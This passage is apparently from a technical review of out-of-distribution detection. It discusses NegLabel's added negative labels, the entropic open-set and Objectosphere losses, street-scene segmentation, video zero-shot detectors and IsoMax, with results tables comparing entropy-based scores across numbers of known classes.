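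For a vision-language model, a class is known if its name is on the list of labels the model is given, whatever the model saw in training. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, showed five softmax models every ImageNet validation photograph twice. The list contained all 1,000 class names the first time but omitted the photograph's own class the second time, so every second answer was wrong. Entropy separated the correct first answers from the second answers with an AUROC of 80% to 85%, compared with 79% to 84% for maximum softmax probability.

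### How NegLabel chooses and uses extra labels

Jiang and colleagues propose NegLabel, a method that adds labels for things outside the known classes. The candidates are nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words. For each candidate, NegLabel measures the distance from its vector to the vector of every known label and takes the 5th percentile of these distances. With 1,000 known classes, this is the distance to roughly the 50th closest label. The distance to the closest label would be less reliable, because a few known labels may be outliers. NegLabel keeps the candidates with the largest 5th-percentile distances, 10,000 by default.

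Softmax then runs over the known and added labels together. The score is the share of probability that the known labels receive:

S = Σ exp(cᵢ/τ) / (Σ exp(cᵢ/τ) + Σ exp(c′ⱼ/τ))

Here cᵢ is the image's cosine similarity with known label i, and c′ⱼ is its cosine similarity with added label j. A low share suggests an unknown class.

This score differs from entropy, and the two can give conflicting results. Suppose huskies and malamutes are known classes and ferns are not. With only the known labels, the model splits the probability evenly between the two breeds for a husky photograph and evenly among eight labels for a fern photograph. After labels are added, the new label "fern" gets 0.95 of the probability for the fern photograph, and one added label gets 0.10 for the husky photograph.

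| | Husky (known) | Fern (unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy with known labels only | 0.69 nats | 2.08 nats |
| Entropy with added labels | 0.95 nats | 0.30 nats |
| Share of probability on known labels | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Entropy ranks the two photographs correctly at first, but wrongly once a label that fits the fern is added. The argument for entropy assumes that the model spreads probability across the classes when the input is unknown, whereas NegLabel works best when the model gives an added label a high probability. Confusion among the known classes does little harm to NegLabel, as with Huang and Li's "others" score. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, CLIP labelled a husky in a shark costume "great white shark", which is also a known class.

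With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as known classes and the four collections that Huang and Li used as unknowns, NegLabel had an average FPR95 of 25.4%. MCM, a detector that uses the maximum softmax probability over the known labels alone, had 43.9%. Part of NegLabel's advantage comes from splitting the 10,000 added labels into 100 groups, computing the share for each group in a separate softmax of 1,100 outputs, and averaging the results. With all the labels in one softmax of 11,000 outputs, FPR95 was 28.2%.

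### Why many weak clues could add up

Jiang and colleagues explain why extra labels help by analysing a simpler score, the number of added labels that an image matches. An image matches a label if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Suppose a known image matches each of the M added labels with probability p₁, and an unknown image does so with a larger probability p₂. If the matches are independent, the counts follow binomial distributions with means Mp₁ and Mp₂. The gap between the means grows in proportion to M, but the standard deviations, √(Mp(1 − p)), grow only in proportion to √M.

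With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.15, a single label is a very weak clue, but 10,000 of them separate the two kinds of image almost perfectly:

| | 100 added labels | 10,000 added labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matches for a known image | 10 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 30 |
| Mean matches for an unknown image | 15 | 1,500 |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 36 |
| AUROC | 86% | almost 100% |
| FPR95 | about 50% | almost 0% |

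For large M the binomial distributions are close to bell curves, which gives

FPR95 ≈ Φ([1.645√(p₁(1 − p₁)) − √M(p₂ − p₁)] / √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. As long as p₂ exceeds p₁, this falls steadily as M grows. Jiang and colleagues extend the result to labels with different match probabilities.

They don't expect the improvement to continue indefinitely. New labels eventually start to overlap in meaning with earlier ones, so the matches stop being independent. Similarly, extra classes help with random outputs only if the old logits don't determine the new ones. Later labels may also fit known images better, raising p₁ toward p₂ or even above it.

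Even slight dependence between labels stops the improvement. If the matches of every pair of labels have a correlation of ρ, M labels separate the counts only as well as M/(1 + (M − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, and adding more labels never raises that number above 100.

*Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) focuses on the rise in p₁. NegLabel takes the words least like the known classes first, so a longer list includes words that fit known images better. In their model, p₁ reaches p₂ when the list contains every candidate. If p₁ rises linearly with r, the fraction of candidates on the list, the separation is proportional to (1 − r)√r. It is greatest at r = 1/3, and adding more labels beyond that point makes detection worse. NegLabel's default of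 10,000 labels is about 15% of the candidates.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the match count alone. With 10,000 labels, its AUROC averaged 78%, ranging from 99% on photographs of plants to 62% on the scenes in Places. The probability share, without grouping, averaged 94%. Evidently, the count performs much worse than it could if the labels were independent, and most of NegLabel's success depends on comparing the added labels with the known ones.

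### More labels or better labels

Jiang and colleagues kept the model and the known classes fixed and varied the number of added labels. They also replaced the labels selected by NegLabel with random words from WordNet.

| Added labels | FPR95, words unlike the known classes | FPR95, random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 46.2% | 41.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 2,000 | 30.4% | 35.0% |
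| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 20,000 | 26.6% | 34.2% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

Adding random words brought almost no further gain after the first 1,000 or 2,000. Words selected by NegLabel continued to help up to 10,000 and then became less effective, as Chen and colleagues' model predicts. The 100 most distant words were useless. Jiang and colleagues explain that these words resemble unknown images as little as they resemble known ones.

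A bigger dictionary doesn't reliably help either. Chen and colleagues attribute this to rare or abstract words such as "metaphysics", which match hardly any photographs, and to synonyms, since "cellphone" adds almost nothing once "smartphone" is on the list. They instead added broad descriptions such as "white creature" and "communal place", which many different unknown images can match. With these labels, FPR95 was 17.5%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel.

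*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, published in September 2026, tests the choice of labels on unknown classes much closer to the known ones. Its test set consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that, on re-examination, showed none of the 1,000 classes. They belong to 522 other classes, many closely related to known ones. For example, a photograph labelled "lynx" shows a black-footed cat, and one labelled "French horn" shows a concert tuba.

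The researchers asked the language model GPT-5.4 for things easily confused with each known class, such as the Dutch shepherd for the German shepherd. Merging ten sets of answers gave an average of 74 labels per class. They then varied how many of these labels they used with NegLabel's score and averaged the results over eight vision-language models.

On NINCO, an older test set whose makers had removed images of ImageNet classes, FPR95 fell from 49.9% with five added labels per known class to 40.6% with 60. On the mislabelled photographs, it levelled off near 59% at 20 to 40 labels per class and rose to 60.9% with all the labels. More labels of the same kind can therefore keep helping on one set of unknowns after they stop helping on another.

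Differences between kinds of label were much larger. The next table gives FPR95, again averaged over the eight models.

| Added labels | Number | Mislabelled photographs | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet words unlike the known classes | 5,000 | 74.6% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Things easily confused with the known classes | about 19,600 | 58.6% | 50.4% | 40.4% |
| Both | about 24,600 | 58.8% | 40.7% | 5.2% |
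| Correct names of the unknown classes | 522 for the mislabelled photographs | 13.8% | 5.3% | not tested |

For the mislabelled photographs, adding the 522 correct names worked far better than adding 24,600 guesses. A real detector wouldn't have those names, but the result shows that the models' features can distinguish most of the photographs once the list includes the right words. For the plants, adding the 19,600 easily confused labels to the WordNet words raised FPR95 from 1.2% to 5.2%. These labels likely take some probability away from known images, so the threshold has to be more lenient.

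None of these figures measures entropy over the longer list, but the researchers did test it with the 1,000 known labels alone. Entropy had the lowest FPR95 of seven scores for four of the eight models, but with those four it still accepted 72% to 83% of the mislabelled photographs.

### Added labels in object detection

*NegAS* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) added labels to a vision-language object detector, a model that finds and labels separate objects in an image. The detector has 20 known classes. It gives each label its own score between 0 and 1 through a sigmoid function, so the scores don't have to sum to one. Its novelty test subtracts the highest added-label score from the highest known-label score and uses neither softmax nor entropy.

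In this June 2026 study, the number of labels had no consistent effect. With labels from a language model and unknown objects from the OpenImages collection, FPR95 was 42% with one added label, 39% with five, 41% with ten, 23% with 20 and 38% with 30. With labels from a dictionary, it stayed between 41% and 46%. Each added label can also raise the highest score that any added label gives a known object, so a longer list covers more unknown objects but also matches more known ones by accident.

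Zhang and colleagues measured coverage as the average similarity between each unknown class and the closest of 20 added labels. Coverage was 0.65 and FPR95 was 9.9% for unknown classes from COCO, another image collection, compared with 0.40 and 23.3% for those from OpenImages. Two collections are too few to establish a trend, but the effect of random noise also suggests that coverage matters. Adding a little noise to the label vectors during training, which makes each label cover a wider range of meanings, lowered FPR95 on OpenImages from 33.4% to 23.3% and made no difference on COCO. The model was not completely fixed, because Zhang and colleagues trained part of the text prompt using the added labels.

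### Longer lists of known classes

All these tests add labels for unknown classes to the output, so K stays the same. Jiang and colleagues also report results for different sets of known classes. With the four collections as unknowns, MCM's average FPR95 was 0.3% for ten ImageNet classes, 2.6% for 20, 32.6% for 100 and 43.9% for all 1,000. CLIP's features were the same every time, so worse features can't explain the increase. But the known photographs changed, and so did the similarity between the classes. With 200 bird species as the known classes, FPR95 was only 7.1%, so the number of known classes doesn't determine the result by itself.

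Miller and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the label list's length. They kept the ImageNet photographs and the models fixed and gradually added the names of other classes that were related to the known ones, but not the most closely related. Both accuracy and the detection of unknown classes got worse.

Another experiment added meaningless strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", to the list of labels and rejected any image that matched one of them best. With 2,500 strings, the ImageBind model rejected more than half of the photographs whose class was missing from the list. But its accuracy on known classes fell from 76.8% to 68.4%, because it also matched many photographs of those classes to the strings. With some models, the strings mainly matched unknown images that already had high uncertainty, so they did little to improve the ranking.

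These results don't support the idea that a longer output alone improves detection. They also don't show what happens when a classifier trains on more classes, because adding a label to a fixed model only compares its existing features with another text. Training on a new class can make the network learn a distinction it didn't make before, as in Long and colleagues' experiment with dog breeds. It can also increase the gaps between logits, whereas NegLabel leaves the cosines and the temperature unchanged.

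Vision-language models also have an advantage over ordinary classifiers because their training data probably included many of the classes that these tests treat as unknown. This would explain why the correct names worked so well. A network trained from scratch on ten kinds of animal may have no feature that distinguishes a fern from moss, and adding outputs would not create one.

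## Detectors trained to give high entropy on unknown inputs

The argument for more classes depends on a network happening to spread its probability over the outputs when the input is unknown. Engineers can also train a network to do this by showing it examples from outside the known classes. These examples stand in for the unknown classes that will appear in use, which nobody can collect in advance. The network then learns to spread its probability on inputs like these examples, whatever the number of known classes.

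### The entropic open-set loss

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed the entropic open-set loss. For a known input it is the usual loss, −log p for the correct class. For a stand-in it is the average of −log p over all K classes:

L = −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

Equal logits minimise this loss. To see why, put the softmax formula into L, which gives

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄

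where z̄ is the average logit. Because the exponential function curves upwards, the average of K exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The sum is therefore at least K exp(z̄), with equality only if all the logits are equal. Taking logarithms gives L ≥ log K. Chan and colleagues use the same rule, Jensen's inequality, in a short proof of their own. Dhamija and colleagues take a longer route, expanding the logarithms around equal probabilities to show that any departure from them raises the loss.

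L is lowest at the output where the entropy is highest, but the two functions differ elsewhere. For the four-class output (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), L is 1.51, close to its minimum of 1.39. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it is 3.46. The slope of L with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/K, which is 0.72 for the largest logit of the second output. If the loss were minus the entropy, that slope would be 0.13, and it would shrink to 0.003 for a top probability of 0.9997. The entropic open-set loss therefore corrects very confident mistakes much faster than minus the entropy would.

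If the last layer has no offsets, all logits are zero when the features are zero, so a network can keep the loss on stand-ins low by giving them short feature vectors. A long feature vector at right angles to every class's weights would also keep the loss low, but a small change in it could make the output confident. For this reason, Dhamija and colleagues added a second version, the Objectosphere loss, which also penalises the length of stand-ins' feature vectors and penalises known inputs whose feature vectors are shorter than a chosen minimum.

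They tested both losses on a small network for the ten handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as stand-ins. The maximum entropy is 2.30 nats.

| | Ordinary training | Entropic open-set loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, known inputs (nats) | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| Mean entropy, unknown inputs (nats) | 0.318 | 1.984 | 2.031 |
| Mean feature length, unknown inputs | 32.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

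Outputs drawn uniformly at random from all probability distributions over ten classes would have a mean entropy of 1.93 nats. Unknown inputs averaged about a sixth of that with ordinary training, and slightly more than 1.93 nats with the entropic open-set loss. With that loss, their entropies varied more than those of random outputs (a standard deviation of 0.39 nats against 0.15).

Detection improved as well. Dhamija and colleagues set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that let through 1% of characters from Devanagari, a script absent from training. At that threshold, the ordinary network accepted and correctly labelled 8% of the digits, while the network trained with the entropic open-set loss did so for 96%. A third network, trained to assign the letters to an eleventh "background" output, reached 75%. They point out that a background output requires the features of all unknown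 inputs to lie in one region. With high entropy as the target, an unknown input can share features with known classes as long as those features are weak.

### Unknown objects in street scenes

Chan and colleagues applied the same loss to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. Their networks had 19 known classes from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They used 46,751 everyday photographs from COCO as stand-ins for unknown inputs, choosing ones that contained no people, cars or other Cityscapes classes. They retrained an already trained network for only four rounds, mixing in about one stand-in for every ten street scenes.

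With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, the share of known pixels wrongly flagged fell from 35% to 9% on LostAndFound, which shows small obstacles on roads, and from 18% to 5% on Fishyscapes, a set of street scenes with pasted-in objects. (The usual FPR95 instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs.) The network's accuracy on the 19 known classes hardly changed.

After retraining, the network's outputs on unknown pixels were still far from uniform. Their median normalised entropy in LostAndFound rose from 0.29 to 0.59, whereas probability distributions drawn uniformly at random over 19 classes would average 0.87. High entropy also remained common on known surfaces. At a normalised threshold of 0.3, the retrained network missed 191 obstacles and flagged 8,068 regions that contained none, slightly more false alarms than before retraining. Chan and colleagues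 therefore added a simple second classifier, which uses each flagged region's entropy, size and shape to decide whether to keep it. This cut the false alarms to 290 but raised the number of missed obstacles to 308.

### Artificial stand-ins

Besides photographs of other objects, averages of two known images can stand in for unknown inputs. *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes* uses them with the same loss. In a toy example, two known classes form interlocking crescents of points on a plane, and the stand-ins are 100 points scattered at random over a surrounding square. A two-class output normally has high entropy only near the decision boundary, so the network has to be trained on the scattered points to give high entropy elsewhere too.

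After detection, the method adds outputs, called empty classes, to the network and trains it to sort the flagged inputs into them by similarity. When the digits 0, 5 and 7 were left out of the original training, the extended network classified 97.9% of those digits correctly, compared with 84.6% when k-means clustering supplied the labels. The number of outputs, K, increases only after detection, so this result isn't evidence about whether entropy is more reliable with a larger K.

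### Entropy against a yes/no detector

Mandal and colleagues provide the best-known comparison that seems to favour a longer output. The task was to name actions in videos from both known and unknown classes, and the system had only descriptions of the unknown ones. A generator learned from the known classes to turn a class description into video features, then produced artificial features for the unknown classes. Mandal and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on these artificial features and real features from known classes. The entropy detector had one output per known class, and its loss rewarded low entropy on real features and high entropy on artificial ones. The other detector gave a yes/no answer.

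After training, the detector sends each video to one of two classifiers, one for known actions and one for unknown actions. The main measure is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown classes, which is low if either accuracy is low. In the results below, the description of each class is a word vector of 300 numbers derived from the action's name. "No detector" means the system without a separate detector.

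| | Olympic Sports | HMDB51 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 8 | 26 | 51 |
| Unknown classes | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| Videos | 783 | 6,766 | 13,320 |
| Harmonic mean, no detector | 47.4 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Harmonic mean, yes/no detector | 49.8 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| Harmonic mean, entropy detector | 53.1 | 36.1 | 37.3 |
| Unknown recognised as unknown, no detector | 72.3% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| Unknown recognised as unknown, entropy detector | 82.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
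| Known recognised as known, no detector | 68.2% | 66.7% | 74.4% |
| Known recognised as known, entropy detector | 73.9% | 71.6% | 76.5% |

The entropy detector's lead over the yes/no detector grew from 3.3 points with eight known classes to 7.0 with 26 and 7.9 with 51. It also recognised more of the unknown inputs as unknown, rising from 82.8% to 92.2%. A stricter threshold can't explain that rise, because the detector also accepted slightly more known inputs with 51 classes than with eight. One would expect both trends if a longer output helped.

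However, the lead grew because the yes/no detector got worse. Compared with having no detector, it added 2.4 points with eight known classes but lost 4.5 with 26 and 4.3 with 51. The entropy detector added 5.7 points with eight classes, 2.5 with 26 and 3.6 with 51. The pattern was similar with descriptions written by people, which were available for two of the datasets. The entropy detector's lead over the yes/no detector grew from 2.6 points with eight known classes to 9.6 with 51, but its gain over no detector fell from 5.1 to 3.9.

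The rise in recognising unknown inputs has a similar problem. Between eight and 51 known classes, the figure rose by 9.4 points with the entropy detector and by 8.8 points without any detector. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from differences between the datasets. UCF101 has 17 times as many videos as Olympic Sports, different actions, and 50 unknown classes instead of eight.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the yes/no detector's failure to the complicated boundaries between many known and unknown classes. That is plausible, but the two detectors differ in their training labels as well as their number of outputs. The entropy detector's loss includes the correct class of each known video, whereas the yes/no detector is trained only on whether a video is known. The extra labels could improve the entropy detector's features even if its final decision used a single number.

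The artificial features may also have hurt the yes/no detector's performance. It was trained on real features for known classes and artificial ones for unknown classes, so it could have learned to tell real features from artificial ones, which is useless in the test because every video there is real. Consistent with this, Mandal and colleagues report that the detector performed reasonably only after it was also trained on artificial features for the known classes.

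A cleaner test would use one dataset, hold its unknown classes and the number of training videos fixed, and vary only the number of known classes. It would also give both detectors the same labels.

### A later comparison with sound and video

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection for Audio-visual Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, Wen (2024) repeated the comparison on videos with sound, using almost the same losses. The table gives the AUROC of each detector. The third method, calibrated stacking, reduces the scores of known classes to counter the classifier's bias towards them, without separately deciding whether an input is novel.

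| | UCF101 | ActivityNet | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes, known and unknown together | 51 | 200 | 276 |
| Yes/no detector | 47.1% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Entropy detector | 87.7% | 67.1% | 72.6% |
| Calibrated stacking | 60.1% | 69.6% | 66.0% |

The entropy detector again beat the yes/no detector on all three datasets. Its lead was largest on the dataset with the fewest classes, at 41 points, compared with 11 and 19 points on the other two. This is the opposite of the trend in Mandal and colleagues' results, although the datasets differ here too.

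Wen blames complicated boundaries, as Mandal and colleagues do, rather than the length of the output. Wen adds that the artificial examples are imprecise and that UCF101 has too few videos for the generator and classifiers to learn from. The yes/no detector performed close to chance on every dataset, and worse than chance on UCF101. These results would be surprising if the large number of classes were the only problem, but they fit a detector that had learned to recognise artificial features.

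The study also shows that training can greatly change the scale of entropy. The thresholds that gave the best harmonic mean were 0.6 nats for VGGSound, 0.024 for UCF101 and 0.00095 for ActivityNet, so they didn't follow the number of classes. Saito and colleagues set the threshold at half of the maximum entropy, which would be 1.15 nats even with only ten known classes. Mandal and colleagues set it at the average entropy of known training examples, which was close to the best value on all three datasets.

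### Confident labels for new faces

A network can be confident about unknown inputs even when it has hundreds of known classes. In *OLÉ*, Lezama, Qiu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise 500 people and tested it on 3,220 photographs of 30 others. With the usual softmax loss, the network typically gave a new face a probability close to 1 for one of the 500.

Lezama and colleagues then added a term to the loss that pulls each person's features towards a line or another low-dimensional subspace, and pushes the subspaces of different people towards right angles. The method uses no photographs of unknown people. After this change, most of the top probabilities for new faces were near 1/500, and the network could reject most new faces without losing much accuracy on the known ones. The error rate on known faces also fell, from 2.5% to 1.6%.

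Lezama and colleagues measured the top probability, but entropy would show the same contrast. A top probability of 0.004 (twice the value for an even split) implies an entropy of at least 5.5 nats, where the maximum is 6.2. The two networks had the same 500 outputs, so the difference came from the features. One possible explanation is that a new face lies along none of the 500 directions and so gives similar, modest logits for many people.

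### IsoMax and the number of classes

Macêdo and colleagues also train without stand-ins for unknown inputs. In their IsoMax loss, each class has a prototype, a learned point in feature space, and the class's logit is the negative distance from the input's features to that point. They multiply all the logits by 10 during training and remove the multiplier when they use the model.

Suppose that, with ten classes, a known input is at distance 1 from its own prototype and 2 from the others. In training, the logit margin is 10, the correct class gets a probability of 0.9996, and the loss is almost zero, so further training barely increases the gap between the distances. In use, the margin is only 1, so the probability drops to 0.23 and the entropy is 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30. An unknown input at distance 1.8 from one prototype and 2 from the rest has an entropy of 2.30. Known and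 unknown inputs both get high entropy, and the detector relies on the small difference between their entropies.

Macêdo and colleagues report that the method's accuracy and detection don't depend on the number of training classes, by which they mean that the multiplier doesn't have to be tuned for a new K. Once it reaches about 10, raising it further makes little difference on any of their datasets. They suggest that this is because the multiplier acts inside an exponential, while the maximum entropy grows only with log K. Detection is still not equally good for every K, as their own results show. The next table gives the AUROC of entropy averaged over several collections of unknown images. The columns with stand-ins add outlier exposure, which trains the network to give high entropy on a separate collection of images.

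| Network and known classes | Usual loss | Usual loss with stand-ins | IsoMax | IsoMax with stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, 10 (CIFAR-10) | 91.9% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet, 100 (CIFAR-100) | 77.4% | 80.5% | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| ResNet, 10 (CIFAR-10) | 91.2% | 97.7% | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| ResNet, 100 (CIFAR-100) | 80.5% | 86.6% | 90.1% | 88.6% |

In every column, entropy did worse with 100 known classes than with 10. IsoMax reduced the difference from 14.5 points to 5.4 for DenseNet and from 10.7 to 6.0 for ResNet. Some of the remaining difference may come from accuracy, which was about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100.

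Training for high entropy on stand-ins didn't remove the disadvantage of 100 classes either. With the usual loss, it improved detection at both values of K, but the gap between ten and 100 classes grew slightly, to 18.0 points for DenseNet and 11.1 for ResNet. With IsoMax, it improved detection for ten classes but worsened it for 100.

### Why the training may not carry over to other unknowns

Among unknown inputs, the loss controls the network's output only for the stand-ins in the training set. The output for other unknown inputs depends on which features the network used to recognise the stand-ins. If one obvious feature separates the stand-ins from all known inputs, the network can reach a low loss from that feature alone, and may still give a confident label to an unknown input that lacks that feature.

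Dhamija and colleagues saw this with a network trained to classify digits. Using handwritten letters as stand-ins for unknown inputs also made the network robust to CIFAR photographs, but using the photographs did not make it robust to letters. Photographs look nothing like digits, so the network can give them high entropy without learning a tight boundary around each digit. Letters consist of strokes similar to those in digits, so giving them high entropy requires a much tighter boundary.

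Stand-ins from the right setting can also be too narrow. Before turning to COCO, Chan and colleagues retrained their network with the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes. It became better at finding other unlabelled objects in Cityscapes but worse at finding the obstacles in LostAndFound, because entropy also rose on many known pixels. On LostAndFound, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how many of the flagged pixels are really unknown, fell from 0.46 to 0.17, whereas retraining with the COCO photographs raised it to 0.76. Chan and colleagues conclude that the unlabelled objects were too specific to Cityscapes and lacked variety.

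The video detectors had an advantage here. Mandal and colleagues generated their artificial features from descriptions of the unknown classes that later appeared in the test, as did Wen. The training data included no real examples of those classes, but it was designed to represent them. The results therefore don't show how well such a detector would handle an action that nobody had listed in advance.

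A detector can be checked before use by training it with some of the stand-in classes and testing it on the others. Dhamija and colleagues recommend this for choosing the settings of the Objectosphere loss. But the results can be too favourable if the held-out stand-ins resemble the ones used in training. In another of their experiments, the ten CIFAR-10 classes were known, half of the broad categories of CIFAR-100 were stand-ins, and the other half were unknowns. With 1% of the unknown images accepted, the entropic open-set loss raised the share of known images accepted and correctly labelled from 23% to 35%, but when the unknowns were photographs of house numbers, it lowered that share from 46% to 43%.
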